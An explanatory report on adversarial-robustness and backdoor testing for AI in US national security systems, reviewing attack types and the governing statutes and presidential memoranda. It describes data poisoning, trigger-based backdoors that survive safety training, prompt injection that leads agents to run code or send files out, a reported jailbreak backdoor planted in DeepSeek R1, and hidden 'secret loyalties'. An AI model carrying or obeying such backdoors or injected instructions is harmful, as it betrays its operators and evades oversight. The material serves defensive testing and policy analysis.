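# Testing AI in US national security systems for adversarial robustness and hidden backdoors

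## The systems, the attacks and the terms

Adversarial robustness testing measures how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model keeps working correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Backdoor testing looks for behaviour that someone has hidden in a model and that appears only under a particular condition. US law and presidential directives require defence and intelligence agencies to test their AI systems and secure them against tampering. The government uses the term test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) for all checks that a system works and meets its requirements. The findings go to an official who formally decides whether to accept the system's remaining risk and let it run, a decision called the authorization to operate.

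### National security systems

Section 3552(b)(6) of title 44 of the United States Code defines "national security system", and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reproduces the definition in a glossary. The term covers information systems that an agency or its contractor uses or operates for intelligence activities, for cryptology related to national security, for command and control of military forces, or in equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also covers systems critical to directly fulfilling a military or intelligence mission, except routine administrative ones such as payroll, and any system that agencies protect at all times under the procedures for classified information. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) uses the same definition and prioritises the cyber defence of these systems.

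Three invented examples show the range of systems. An image classifier labels the vehicles in a drone's video feed as trucks, buses or tanks. A translation model in an intelligence agency turns intercepted messages into English for analysts who may not read the original language. A language-model agent on a classified network searches files, runs code and drafts reports. An agent here is software that repeatedly prompts a language model, carries out the action the model selects and feeds the result back into the next prompt. An adversary may have influenced the input to all three, because the drone films whatever is on the ground, the agency's targets write the messages, and documents reach the classified network from outside.

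Since 2025, executive documents have called the Department of Defense the Department of War. In September 2026, President Trump also ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The order defines SI by the existing statutory definition of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so "SI security" means AI security.

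### How training makes a model

Training a classifier starts with a large set of examples and their correct labels, say aerial photographs of trucks, buses and tanks. The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights, often millions or billions of them. The training program runs a photograph through the formula, compares the output with the label and computes a penalty for the difference, which engineers call the loss. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and goes on to the next batch. Over many rounds it looks for the weights w that make this quantity as small as possible:

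(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training photograph, yᵢ its label, f the model, L the loss and n the number of photographs. The quantity is an average over the training set, and no term in it refers to an adversary.

Developers train a language model in much the same way, except that the label is the next word or word fragment in a text. After this pre-training on huge amounts of internet text, they commonly fine-tune the model on sample answers that people wrote. Then they adjust it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards the kinds of output that human raters preferred.

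A programmer can find the line of code that sets when a conventional program raises an alarm, but a model has no such line. Its output for one photograph comes from a very large number of multiplications and additions, and most of the weights involved also affect its output for other photographs. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025; NIST AI 100-2e2025), warns that organisations may be unable to audit weights for vulnerabilities as they often can with open-source software. Researchers in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can identify some of the features a network computes, and the taxonomy lists this among the proposed ways to find a backdoor. But nobody has a general procedure for working out everything a model will do from the numbers in its weights file, so testers learn about a model mostly by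 running it.

### Errors, vulnerabilities and backdoors

Suppose the drone classifier labels a bus as a tank. This may be an ordinary error, perhaps because few of the training photographs showed buses in fog and the model does badly in those conditions. Such faults involve no adversary, and Vassilev and colleagues leave them out of their taxonomy. Ordinary testing is meant to find them. The tester keeps some labelled photographs out of the training set, runs the model on them and counts the mistakes.

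The cause may also be a vulnerability, a weakness that arose in training without anyone planting it and that an attacker exploits through the input. One possible explanation is that models rely on patterns that predict the label well in the training data but have little to do with what people look at. An attacker who works out which patterns matter can change them so that the bus still looks like a bus to a person. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

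A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately hid in a model, and its trigger is the word, pattern or situation that activates it. Many researchers call a backdoor a "trojan". According to the glossary of Vassilev and colleagues, the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, because a common one would damage the model's everyday performance and make users suspicious.

A good score on an ordinary test says a fair amount about errors and very little about the other two faults. Road signs provide a well-known image example. Eykholt and colleagues, whose attack Vassilev and colleagues describe, put black and white stickers on road signs and so misled a vision classifier in a variety of physical conditions. Suppose that classifier had earlier scored 99% on ten thousand ordinary photographs of signs. The score would have been perfectly accurate, and no help, since none of the photographs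 had stickers in those places and the attackers picked the places because the model failed there. Accuracy measures performance in the average case. Robustness concerns the worst case, which for a single input x with label y is

max L(f(x + δ; w), y)

where the maximum runs over every change δ that the attacker is able to make. The two can even pull against each other. Systems that developers optimise for accuracy alone tend to be less robust, so a better ordinary score may come with a model that is easier to attack.

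The translation model provides a text example of a backdoor. Chen and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues summarise, built backdoors for machine translation using character-, word- or sentence-level triggers designed to preserve the meaning of the text. A trigger of this kind, such as an unusual turn of phrase, could make the model render "attack" as "exercise". If the phrase occurs in one sentence in a million, a test set of 10,000 sentences has about a 1% chance of containing it. Even if it did, the tester would see one bad translation among 10,000 and would probably put it down to ordinary error.

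Ordinary tests do catch cruder sabotage. If an attacker corrupts the training data to make a model useless, its accuracy drops sharply, and anyone monitoring the usual metrics should notice.

A vulnerability and a backdoor differ in how the fault got into the model, and a tester may not be able to tell that from the weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues constructed small "universal" perturbations, each of which makes a classifier get most images wrong when added to them. A tester who found one without knowing its origin could easily mistake it for a backdoor trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. An agency still has good reason to ask which it has found. A vulnerability calls for better training or for protection around the model. A backdoor means that someone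 tampered with the data, the training process or the finished model file, so everything else from the same source is suspect. Legislators do not always separate the two. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that is not yet law, defines an "artificial intelligence security vulnerability" broadly enough to cover both and refers to the NIST taxonomy for the techniques.

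### Attacks along the life of a model

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it produce the outputs the attacker prefers, or extract private information from it. With generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, an attacker may also want to bypass the owner's restrictions on use. The National Security Agency's Super Intelligence Security Center, which works on the security of AI in national security systems, describes its subject more briefly as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing".

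The taxonomy separates predictive AI, such as the drone classifier, from generative AI. For each, it groups attacks first by the attacker's goal and lists supply-chain attacks separately. It also distinguishes attacks during training from attacks after deployment. A tester can instead group the same attacks by four stages in a model's life: data, training, distribution and use.

Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. In 2017 Gu and colleagues proposed BadNets, the first backdoor attack of this sort. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Attackers have more opportunities to poison large language models, because developers gather text from so many places that usually no single organisation controls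 all of it. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy one of the listed domains and replace its content.

Someone with access to the training process can alter the code, the weights or the structure of the network. An agency that hands training to an outside company with more computing power takes on this risk. An attacker can also poison the human ratings that guide reinforcement learning so that a chosen word or phrase becomes a universal jailbreak, an input that makes a language model ignore its safety rules.

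Many developers start from a model that another organisation has trained, so an attacker can publish a pre-trained model with a backdoor in it and wait for people to build on it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such backdoors survived fine-tuning by a later user, and other research in which they survived additional safety training.

Once a model is in use, attackers work through its inputs. They would use adversarial examples against the drone classifier, which is known as an evasion attack. They would more likely use prompt injection against the agent, hiding instructions in material the model reads that are meant to make it act against its user. Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data through one channel. A document that the agent has to summarise can contain a command, and an agent with tools may carry it out, for instance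 by running code or sending files elsewhere. Attackers can also query a deployed model to recover its training data or details of its design.

A backdoor attack usually needs access twice, first to plant the behaviour and later to present the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that, among attacks on predictive models such as classifiers, it is the only kind in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the later inputs. Presenting the trigger could well be the harder step on an isolated classified network. It is much easier against a drone, since anyone on the ground can put an object in view of the camera. If the trigger is something that will happen anyway, such as a date, the attacker doesn't need to present it at all.

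Most documented attacks outside the laboratory are evasion attacks. The face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. Poisoning is harder to carry out, and the real cases that Vassilev and colleagues report involve systems that kept learning from what the public sent them. One was Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which the company took down after less than 24 hours on Twitter in 2016. None of the systems attacked was a national security system, so these cases are a weak guide to what a state intelligence service would attempt.

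### Access, adaptive attacks and success rates

A tester with white-box access has the model's weights, while a tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Vassilev and colleagues apply the same terms to attackers, and their white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data. They call the cases in between gray-box, such as an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its weights.

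A white-box test measures how a model performs against the worst case, an attacker who holds its weights. Few real adversaries will have the weights of a classified model, but keeping them secret gives only limited protection. Recent black-box methods can fool a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can instead develop adversarial examples on a substitute model and transfer them to the target. Some attackers use only simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples made this way among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain.

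In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence or detector and designs the attack to defeat it. A defence that stops well-known attacks may fail immediately against an attack designed for it. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 published defences. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, but they concede that many evaluations fall short because this is difficult and slow.

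The usual measure in all these tests is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted. The rate depends on what the tester counts as success, since getting the drone classifier to give a tank any wrong label is easier than getting it to answer "bus". It also depends on what counts as an attempt. If a prompt injection works once in a hundred tries, the rate is 1%, but an attacker who can send a hundred documents has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, provided the tries are independent. Each rate describes one attack on one model, so a low rate may only mean that the attack was weak. For a backdoor, testers report the success rate on inputs that contain the trigger alongside the accuracy on clean inputs, and a competent attacker will have made sure that both are high.

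## What federal law and policy require

Statutes and presidential memoranda govern the testing of AI in national security systems. Congress puts most of its requirements in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy act. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the NDAA, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). Presidents issue national security memoranda, which are orders to the executive branch. A statute stays in force until it expires or Congress repeals it, but a later president can cancel a memorandum in one sentence, as President Trump did in June 2026 with his predecessor's memorandum on AI.

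These laws and policies mostly bind the Secretary of Defense and the heads of the intelligence agencies, who pass obligations on to AI companies through contracts. Most of the orders require officials to write something, such as a security policy or a set of test methods. As a result, a tester at the end of 2026 has a clear duty to test but very little law on how to do it.

### The defence authorization act for 2026

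The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. It contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many meant to speed up adoption (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A few concern testing or tampering.

Section 1512 contains the broadest security duty. Its text, which ETO AGORA's online archive of AI laws lists as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for the Department's AI systems and the models in them. The policy must address seven threats: model tampering, prompt injection, jailbreaks, supply-chain attacks, data leakage, model extraction (reconstructing a model by querying it) and model serialization attacks (hiding malicious code in a saved model file so that it runs when a computer loads the file).

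The list leaves out adversarial examples and data poisoning. It is not exhaustive, because the word "including" introduces it, and another clause calls for testing, auditing and monitoring standards that protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", which is broad enough to cover both. Still, a tester who planned only from the list would work mostly on language models and the supply chain, and might never check whether a sticker on a truck can fool an image recognition system.

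Congress also ordered a review of how well the Department's AI security practices work, with a report due to the two Armed Services Committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in existing measures and assess the risk from AI software that staff use with or without permission, including models from companies in foreign countries of concern. It is unconfirmed whether the Department met either deadline. Section 1512 does not require the Department to publish the policy or the report, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the policy is late or just unpublished.

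*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (ETO AGORA, 2025) requires the Secretary to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI that the Department acquires. The Secretary must then impose those standards on contractors by amending the Department's procurement regulations or taking similar action. The standards would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI under an agreement with the Department. The framework must cover supply-chain risks (such as data poisoning), adversarial tampering, theft, insider threats, continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

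The technology to protect includes source code, weights, training data, development methods and the software that evaluates whether a model is trustworthy. An attacker who can alter the evaluation software may be able to make a tampered model pass.

The requirements should be stricter where the risk is higher, with the strictest level giving the most capable systems protection similar to that of a national security system. Congress wanted the framework to build on NIST's security publications and on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Department's scheme for checking contractors' security. It also told the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

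Section 1513 sets no due date for the framework or the contract rules. Its only deadline was 16 June 2026, for a status update to the congressional defence committees, and delivery of that update is unconfirmed. The section by itself puts no new security requirement on contractors until the Secretary changes the contract rules.

Section 1532 bans certain foreign AI. Applying such a ban requires knowing where a model came from but doesn't require testing its behaviour. A model's origin can be hard to establish when its developer has built on another organisation's model. A ban on foreign models also doesn't protect against a domestic model that someone has tampered with.

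Section 1533 comes closest to ordering a standard test. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the Secretary had to set up a team under the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer by 1 June 2026. The team must complete an assessment framework for AI models by 1 June 2027. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and rules for documenting model development. It must also let the Department use other agencies' assessments, which could reduce repeated testing. The Secretary must designate organisations to lead on particular kinds of AI application by 1 January 2027, and finish assessing all "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028, seven months after the framework is due.

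To count as a major system, a system must meet three conditions. It must be part of an information system, or materially affect one, whose compromise would do serious harm. It must support military operations or other functions of the Department, which nearly any deployed system does. And at least 500 of the Department's users must use it each year. This threshold makes sense for office software but suits weapons poorly. If only 300 operators a year use the drone classifier, it is exempt from the mandatory assessment, however much harm it could do by mislabelling a bus. The section does not define "user", so an official could perhaps reach 500 by counting everyone who relies on the labels. The language-model agent, which thousands of analysts use on a classified network, would easily qualify.

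Section 1533 does not mention adversarial attacks either. The team may cover them under "security requirements", or it could produce a framework that only measures ordinary performance and checks compliance with existing cybersecurity rules. The Secretary must brief Congress within 30 days of the framework's completion, so Congress should learn by then which approach the team took.

### The intelligence agencies

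A separate part of the same act covers the intelligence community. Section 6603, whose text appears in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, requires the community's Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, or another officer designated by the Director of National Intelligence, to establish standards for testing models "in proportion to risk". The standards must include benchmarks and methods for common uses, and the section lists machine translation, object detection and object recognition. The section therefore covers the translation model in the earlier example.

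The standards must measure nine qualities, including performance, efficacy, fairness, lawfulness, safety and trustworthiness, but not security or robustness. An official could interpret "safety" or "trustworthiness" to include adversarial testing, and probably should, but could also comply with a benchmark of ordinary translation accuracy. The requirement has no deadline.

Section 6603 also requires the Chief AI Officer to set standards for a secure computing environment, at suitable levels of classification, in which agencies can test a model before they buy it. The intelligence community's AI policies must apply as far as possible to publicly available models that agencies host on classified systems, so an agency can't treat a model as already vetted merely because the public uses it.

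Section 6602, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), requires the head of each intelligence agency to track and evaluate the performance of the AI that the agency buys or builds. Agencies must also promote sharing custom code, models and weights with one another. Sharing could avoid much duplicated testing, but it would also spread any backdoor in a shared model to the agencies that receive it, so they need the model's test record along with its weights.

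### NSPM-11 and the missing methods

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It binds the Department of Defense, the intelligence community and any other agency that develops, deploys or uses national security systems. Section 2(c) requires these agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and orders "rigorous" security and functionality measures, including testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Agencies must also ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

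The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including conditions the system wasn't intended for. A drone classifier that copes with fog and dust could meet that definition. Adversarial robustness is a stricter property, and the definition allows tests for it without requiring them. The memorandum's definition of AI security, which covers the integrity and availability of systems from design to deployment, is a firmer basis for those tests.

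Three later provisions should turn these principles into working rules. Section 3(c) gave the director of the Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body that sets rules for these systems, 90 days to issue a policy on governing AI in such systems. That made the policy due about 3 September 2026. It should be as consistent as appropriate with the AI rules for the rest of the government.

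Section 5(e) orders a joint strategy for AI risk management, with guidance that sets baseline security practices. The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Defense and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days, until about 3 October, to submit the strategy to White House officials for review.

Section 5(f) matters most to testers. It ordered the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense, acting through the NSA director, to submit standardised TEVV methods for AI in national security, also by about 3 October. The methods must cover "conformity verification" (checking that a system meets a specification) and sustaining high-security AI systems after deployment.

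It is unconfirmed whether the agencies met the September and October dates. The October date applies only to submitting the methods for review, and the memorandum sets no date for publishing them. It also provides for "appropriate classification levels" and publication "where appropriate", so some or all of the methods may never be public. Secrecy would be understandable, since an attacker could learn from a published test protocol what the testers will not look for. But outside researchers could not check a secret protocol, and a contractor without a clearance might not know what its model had to pass.

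The same memorandum orders agencies to make the most advanced commercial models broadly available "without delay". Agencies had 120 days to update their procurement processes for quicker adoption, the same deadline as for the review of the test methods. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that eight technology companies agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the Department's classified networks. Those agreements came before the order to standardise the tests.

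NSPM-11 also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress funds it. Agencies can make exceptions for testing when they would otherwise have to end a contract with a company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. An exception can last up to a year, and the agency head must report it to the White House within 30 days.

NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) of October 2024. NSM-25, whose text is in ETO AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), made the AI Safety Institute at NIST the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing before and after release. President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance immediately, but the new policy for national security systems was not due for another 90 days.

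### NSPM-12 and the powers of the NSA director

A week later, on 12 June, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), on the cybersecurity of national security systems. Its provisions on evaluation and emergency orders don't mention AI, but they apply to AI contained in these systems. The memorandum makes the NSA director the National Manager for national security systems. The director must run a technical centre that evaluates and certifies the systems' security, and must develop government-wide measures of how well agencies defend them. The director may also examine a system for weaknesses that a foreign power could exploit, after telling the chief information officer of the agency that owns it.

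The strongest power is the emergency directive. When the director knows of or reasonably suspects a threat or vulnerability that puts national security systems at substantial risk, the director may order an agency to take any lawful action in operating the affected system, even if a contractor runs it for the agency. Intelligence that an adversary is able and intends to attack is also enough. Suppose a tester finds a phrase that makes the translation model turn "attack" into "exercise", but cannot tell whether someone planted it. The director could order the agency to take the model out of service before anyone knows the cause, because the memorandum requires only reasonable suspicion.

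CNSS can also issue directives, and agencies must comply with them. Unless CNSS decides otherwise, NIST's relevant standards apply to national security systems as a minimum, which gives testers a baseline for conventional security controls. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI would not give them a similar test limit, because it sets no maximum attack success rate.

The memorandum set several other deadlines. The NSA director had until 11 August 2026 to recommend new standards for reporting incidents on national security systems, including thresholds for mandatory reports. CNSS then had 60 days to adopt them as appropriate, and agencies had 60 days after the standards were released to change their procedures. If the NSA director and CNSS both used all their time, the agencies' deadline would fall on about 9 December 2026. CNSS also had 90 days to review its existing policies and another 90 to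 rescind or harmonise those it chose, a period that ends on the same day. It is unconfirmed whether these steps have been completed. An official who relies on an older CNSS instruction should check that it is still in force.

### Backdoors by implication, and no pass mark

Several clauses cover backdoors, although the word "backdoor" does not appear in sections 1512, 1513, 1533 and 6603 or in NSPM-11. In section 1512, "model tampering" fits editing the weights of a finished model, and "supply chain attacks" fits publishing a poisoned model. Section 1513 names data poisoning, the method used in BadNets.

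These clauses apply less clearly when the developer plants the backdoor, since a company that trains hidden behaviour into its own model has not obviously tampered with anything. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 closes most of this gap by treating the supplier as a possible adversary. It rules out any commercial entity's ability to disable or degrade a system, and a backdoor gives its owner that ability. The section also requires confidentiality, which a backdoor would breach if it leaked files while the system kept working normally.

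Agencies may meet the section 2(c) duty through "contractual clauses or other means". A clause in which the supplier promises not to interfere gives the government a remedy if it discovers a backdoor, but doesn't help it find one. An agency that takes the duty seriously has to search the model or control how the developer made it, preferably both, though an agency in a hurry could cite the contract alone as compliance.

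The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess vulnerabilities, including possible backdoors, in adversaries' AI systems used in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the American economy. The recommendation does not require defence agencies to search American models for backdoor triggers.

None of the binding texts sets a pass mark. A usable one would have to specify the attack, the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the maximum success rate. For example, a rule might require that an adaptive attacker with white-box access and 1,000 attempts per image succeed on no more than 5% of images. Instead, section 6603 calls for testing in proportion to risk, section 1513 for a risk-based framework, and NSPM-11 for "rigorous" measures that assure "appropriate" integrity and reliability.

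Congress had good reason not to write a numeric limit into law. A limit that suits a drone classifier has little meaning for an agent that can run code. Attacks also improve faster than Congress amends statutes, so a fixed test would soon measure resistance to outdated attacks.

Because the rules set no limit for acceptable test results, two agencies could get the same results for the same model, and one could approve it while the other refused, with both in compliance. A supplier can also argue that any limit an agency picks is arbitrary.

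If officials set a pass mark, it will probably be in a document they have yet to write or release. Conformity verification under NSPM-11 needs a specification to verify against. Section 1533 requires performance standards and assessment levels that depend on the risk of each use. Until a pass mark is set, the official who signs the authorization to operate has to choose the limit.

### Voluntary testing and pending bills

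Companies can legally decline some testing of their AI models. The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for voluntary testing before release, and government agencies have voluntary testing agreements with AI companies. NSPM-11 tells agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies. These partnerships may include joint exercises in attacking AI systems. Agencies must comply with section 2(c) whether or not their suppliers take part in any voluntary arrangement.

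Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed making it compulsory for some AI companies to share certain information with the Department of Defense. According to Vincent, their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Department. The companies would have to disclose who has access to model weights and training, any sabotage of data or models, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities in a model within seven days of finding that they are material. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

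The bill would not require any tests, but it could help testers a good deal. A record of who could change the model's weights, and of any suspected sabotage, may narrow the search for a backdoor more than many hours of querying the model. The dollar threshold would exclude smaller suppliers, such as a company that trains a specialised image model for one drone programme.

On 2 June, Gillibrand had introduced another bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), to provide for "secure and accountable" use of AI by the Department. It went to the Committee on Armed Services. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act is also still a bill.

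The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027 is further along. The House passed its version on 22 July 2026, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text that draws on the House version and the committee's own bill. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions that day and that the two still differed. The act was therefore not law on 8 December and imposed no requirements.

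Three sections of an early House draft, summarised in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (subcommittee print, May 2026), would affect testers. Section 1501 would create a programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Department. Lawyers at Wiley Rein called it the first of its kind. Brown's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* adds that the programme would protect people who make disclosures, but that other details are vague. Such a programme could stop one command from deploying a model in which another had already found a backdoor trigger.

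Section 1512 of the print would create a framework for quickly bringing AI models onto the Department's shared platforms, including security checks and authorization. Section 1513 would have the Department update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences decisions to use force, with rules for testing and for "rapid revalidation". The 2026 act, which is law, uses the same numbers for different provisions. Its section 1512 is the security policy, and its section 1513 is the contractor framework.

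It is unconfirmed whether those three sections survived the negotiations, so an agency should treat them as proposals. Some neighbouring provisions did reach the December text, with new section numbers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists a repository of test facilities with regional test hubs under section 217, renumbered from section 213 in May. Section 218 would change an alternative route for testing and evaluating certain acquisition programmes.

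Section 234 would start a pilot programme on automated data security posture management for AI systems. Such tools find where an organisation keeps its sensitive data and check who can access it. They could make it harder to poison a training set on the Department's own servers, but they don't examine how the trained model behaves.

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the Senate's earlier version had over a dozen provisions on AI. That version would also have standardised the procedures and paperwork of the Department's risk management framework, the process that leads to an authorization to operate. Authorising officials would have had the same forms to fill in, but the change would not have given them a limit to apply.

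### Requirements, deadlines and status

The table gives the position on 8 December 2026. "Unconfirmed" means that the date has passed and delivery has not been established either way.

| Requirement | Body bound | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security policy (2026 act, s. 1512) | Secretary of Defense | 16 June 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Report on AI security practices (s. 1512) | Secretary of Defense | 31 August 2026 | Unconfirmed |
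| Contractor security framework (s. 1513) | Secretary of Defense, then contractors | None for the framework; status update due 16 June 2026 | Update unconfirmed |
| Ban on certain foreign AI (s. 1532) | Department of Defense | Standing ban | Enacted |
| Assessment team (s. 1533) | Secretary of Defense | 1 June 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Leads for AI applications (s. 1533) | Secretary of Defense | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
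| Assessment framework (s. 1533) | Team under the Chief Digital and AI Officer | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Assessment of major AI systems (s. 1533) | Secretary of Defense | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |
| Testing standards for intelligence agencies (s. 6603) | Intelligence community's Chief AI Officer or another designated officer | None | Enacted; no completion date |
| Assurance and testing of all AI adopted (NSPM-11, s. 2(c)) | Agencies with national security systems | Continuing | In force |
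| AI policy for national security systems (NSPM-11, s. 3(c)) | CNSS and the budget office director | About 3 September 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Baseline AI security practices (NSPM-11, s. 5(e)) | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of Defense, NSA director | About 3 October 2026, for review | Unconfirmed |
| Standard TEVV methods (NSPM-11, s. 5(f)) | Secretary of Defense through the NSA director; Director of National Intelligence | About 3 October 2026, for review | Unconfirmed |
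| Recommended incident-reporting standards (NSPM-12) | NSA director | 11 August 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Testing before release (executive order of 2 June 2026) | No company; voluntary | None | In force |
| Reporting by large AI contractors (Banks-Gillibrand bill) | Secretary of Defense, then contractors | Rules due 180 days after enactment | Proposed |
| Defence authorization act for 2027 | Nobody until enacted | None yet | Negotiated text released 8 December 2026 |

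## Setting the scope and getting access

No binding rule specifies which attacks a model must withstand, so the tester and the authorising official have to choose them. They also have to decide how much access to demand from the supplier, because a tester could not detect some attacks through an ordinary user interface.

### Writing a threat statement

A threat statement names an attacker, a point of entry, a goal and the harm that would follow. For the translation model in an intelligence agency, it might read:

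> A foreign intelligence service publishes web pages containing false translations, and the model's developer collects them as training data. The model then translates "attack" as "exercise" whenever a rare phrase appears, and analysts miss a warning.

Each part shapes the test. A foreign service can probably obtain much of the same public text as the developer and try its false translations on a model of its own, so the tester should assume a skilled attacker. But the service can't see the classified model's output, so it can't refine its trigger by querying the real system. Because the attack enters through web text, the tester needs the training data or at least a list of its sources. Given the attacker's goal, the attack succeeds only if the translation turns "attack" into something harmless, not if it is merely clumsy. The harm determines how much effort the search deserves.

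Writing the statement out can also expose a wrong assumption, such as that an attacker has little chance of presenting a trigger to a model on an isolated classified network. Here the service can do so by using the phrase in its own messages, because the agency intercepts them and feeds them to the model.

A second statement for the same model could involve a smuggler who has no access to the training data and writes in slang and misspellings to confuse the translation. The analysts might miss just as much, but the tester would need altered messages rather than a list of training sources. The tester should also write down which threats the test leaves out. Testing whether an analyst can jailbreak the translation model into writing insults is probably not worth a week's work, but the authorising official should know that the test didn't cover it.

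### Who could have tampered with the model

The cheapest attack needs only a website or a public code repository. *AI Integrity*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. He placed malicious text in public repositories that were used to train the model, and users could then get past its safety rules. One person did this alone, so a state could attempt it too. Still, a jailbreak is easier to notice than a false translation that appears once in a million sentences. An outsider also can't be sure that a developer will collect the poisoned text or keep it.

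Reading samples of the data is a weak defence. If the foreign service gets 1,000 false sentence pairs into a training set of 100 million, a reviewer who reads 10,000 pairs at random has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of seeing even one of them.

An insider at the developer has much better opportunities to plant a backdoor, because they can change the weights after the data reviewers have finished and run the company's own tests to make sure the backdoor stays hidden. Clean training data therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor planted by an insider. The useful evidence is a reliable record of who changed what. IAPS recommends access controls, tamper-proof logs and insider-threat programmes.

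IAPS also warns of "secret loyalties", in which a model works towards an attacker's aims in many situations without a trigger. It judged that models at the time lacked the situational awareness and agency for this, but might soon acquire them. That judgement is now too old to justify leaving secret loyalties out of a test of a capable agent.

A foreign developer that releases open weights, which anyone can download, controls every stage of training and may answer to a hostile government. The tester gets the weights, but usually not the training data or the logs. According to IAPS, political bias is the least worrying result, because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. A backdoor with a narrow trigger would be much harder to find. Even with the statutory ban on certain foreign AI, the tester has to ask which model an American supplier built on.

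### The supplier as the threat: the Anthropic case

A supplier can pose a risk without hiding anything, by forbidding some uses in its contract, training the model to refuse them, or changing the model in an update. The Department of Defense treated Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, as this kind of risk, and the courts have not finally settled whether the department acted lawfully.

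Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeal court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March he determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. On 6 March the department's Chief Information Officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

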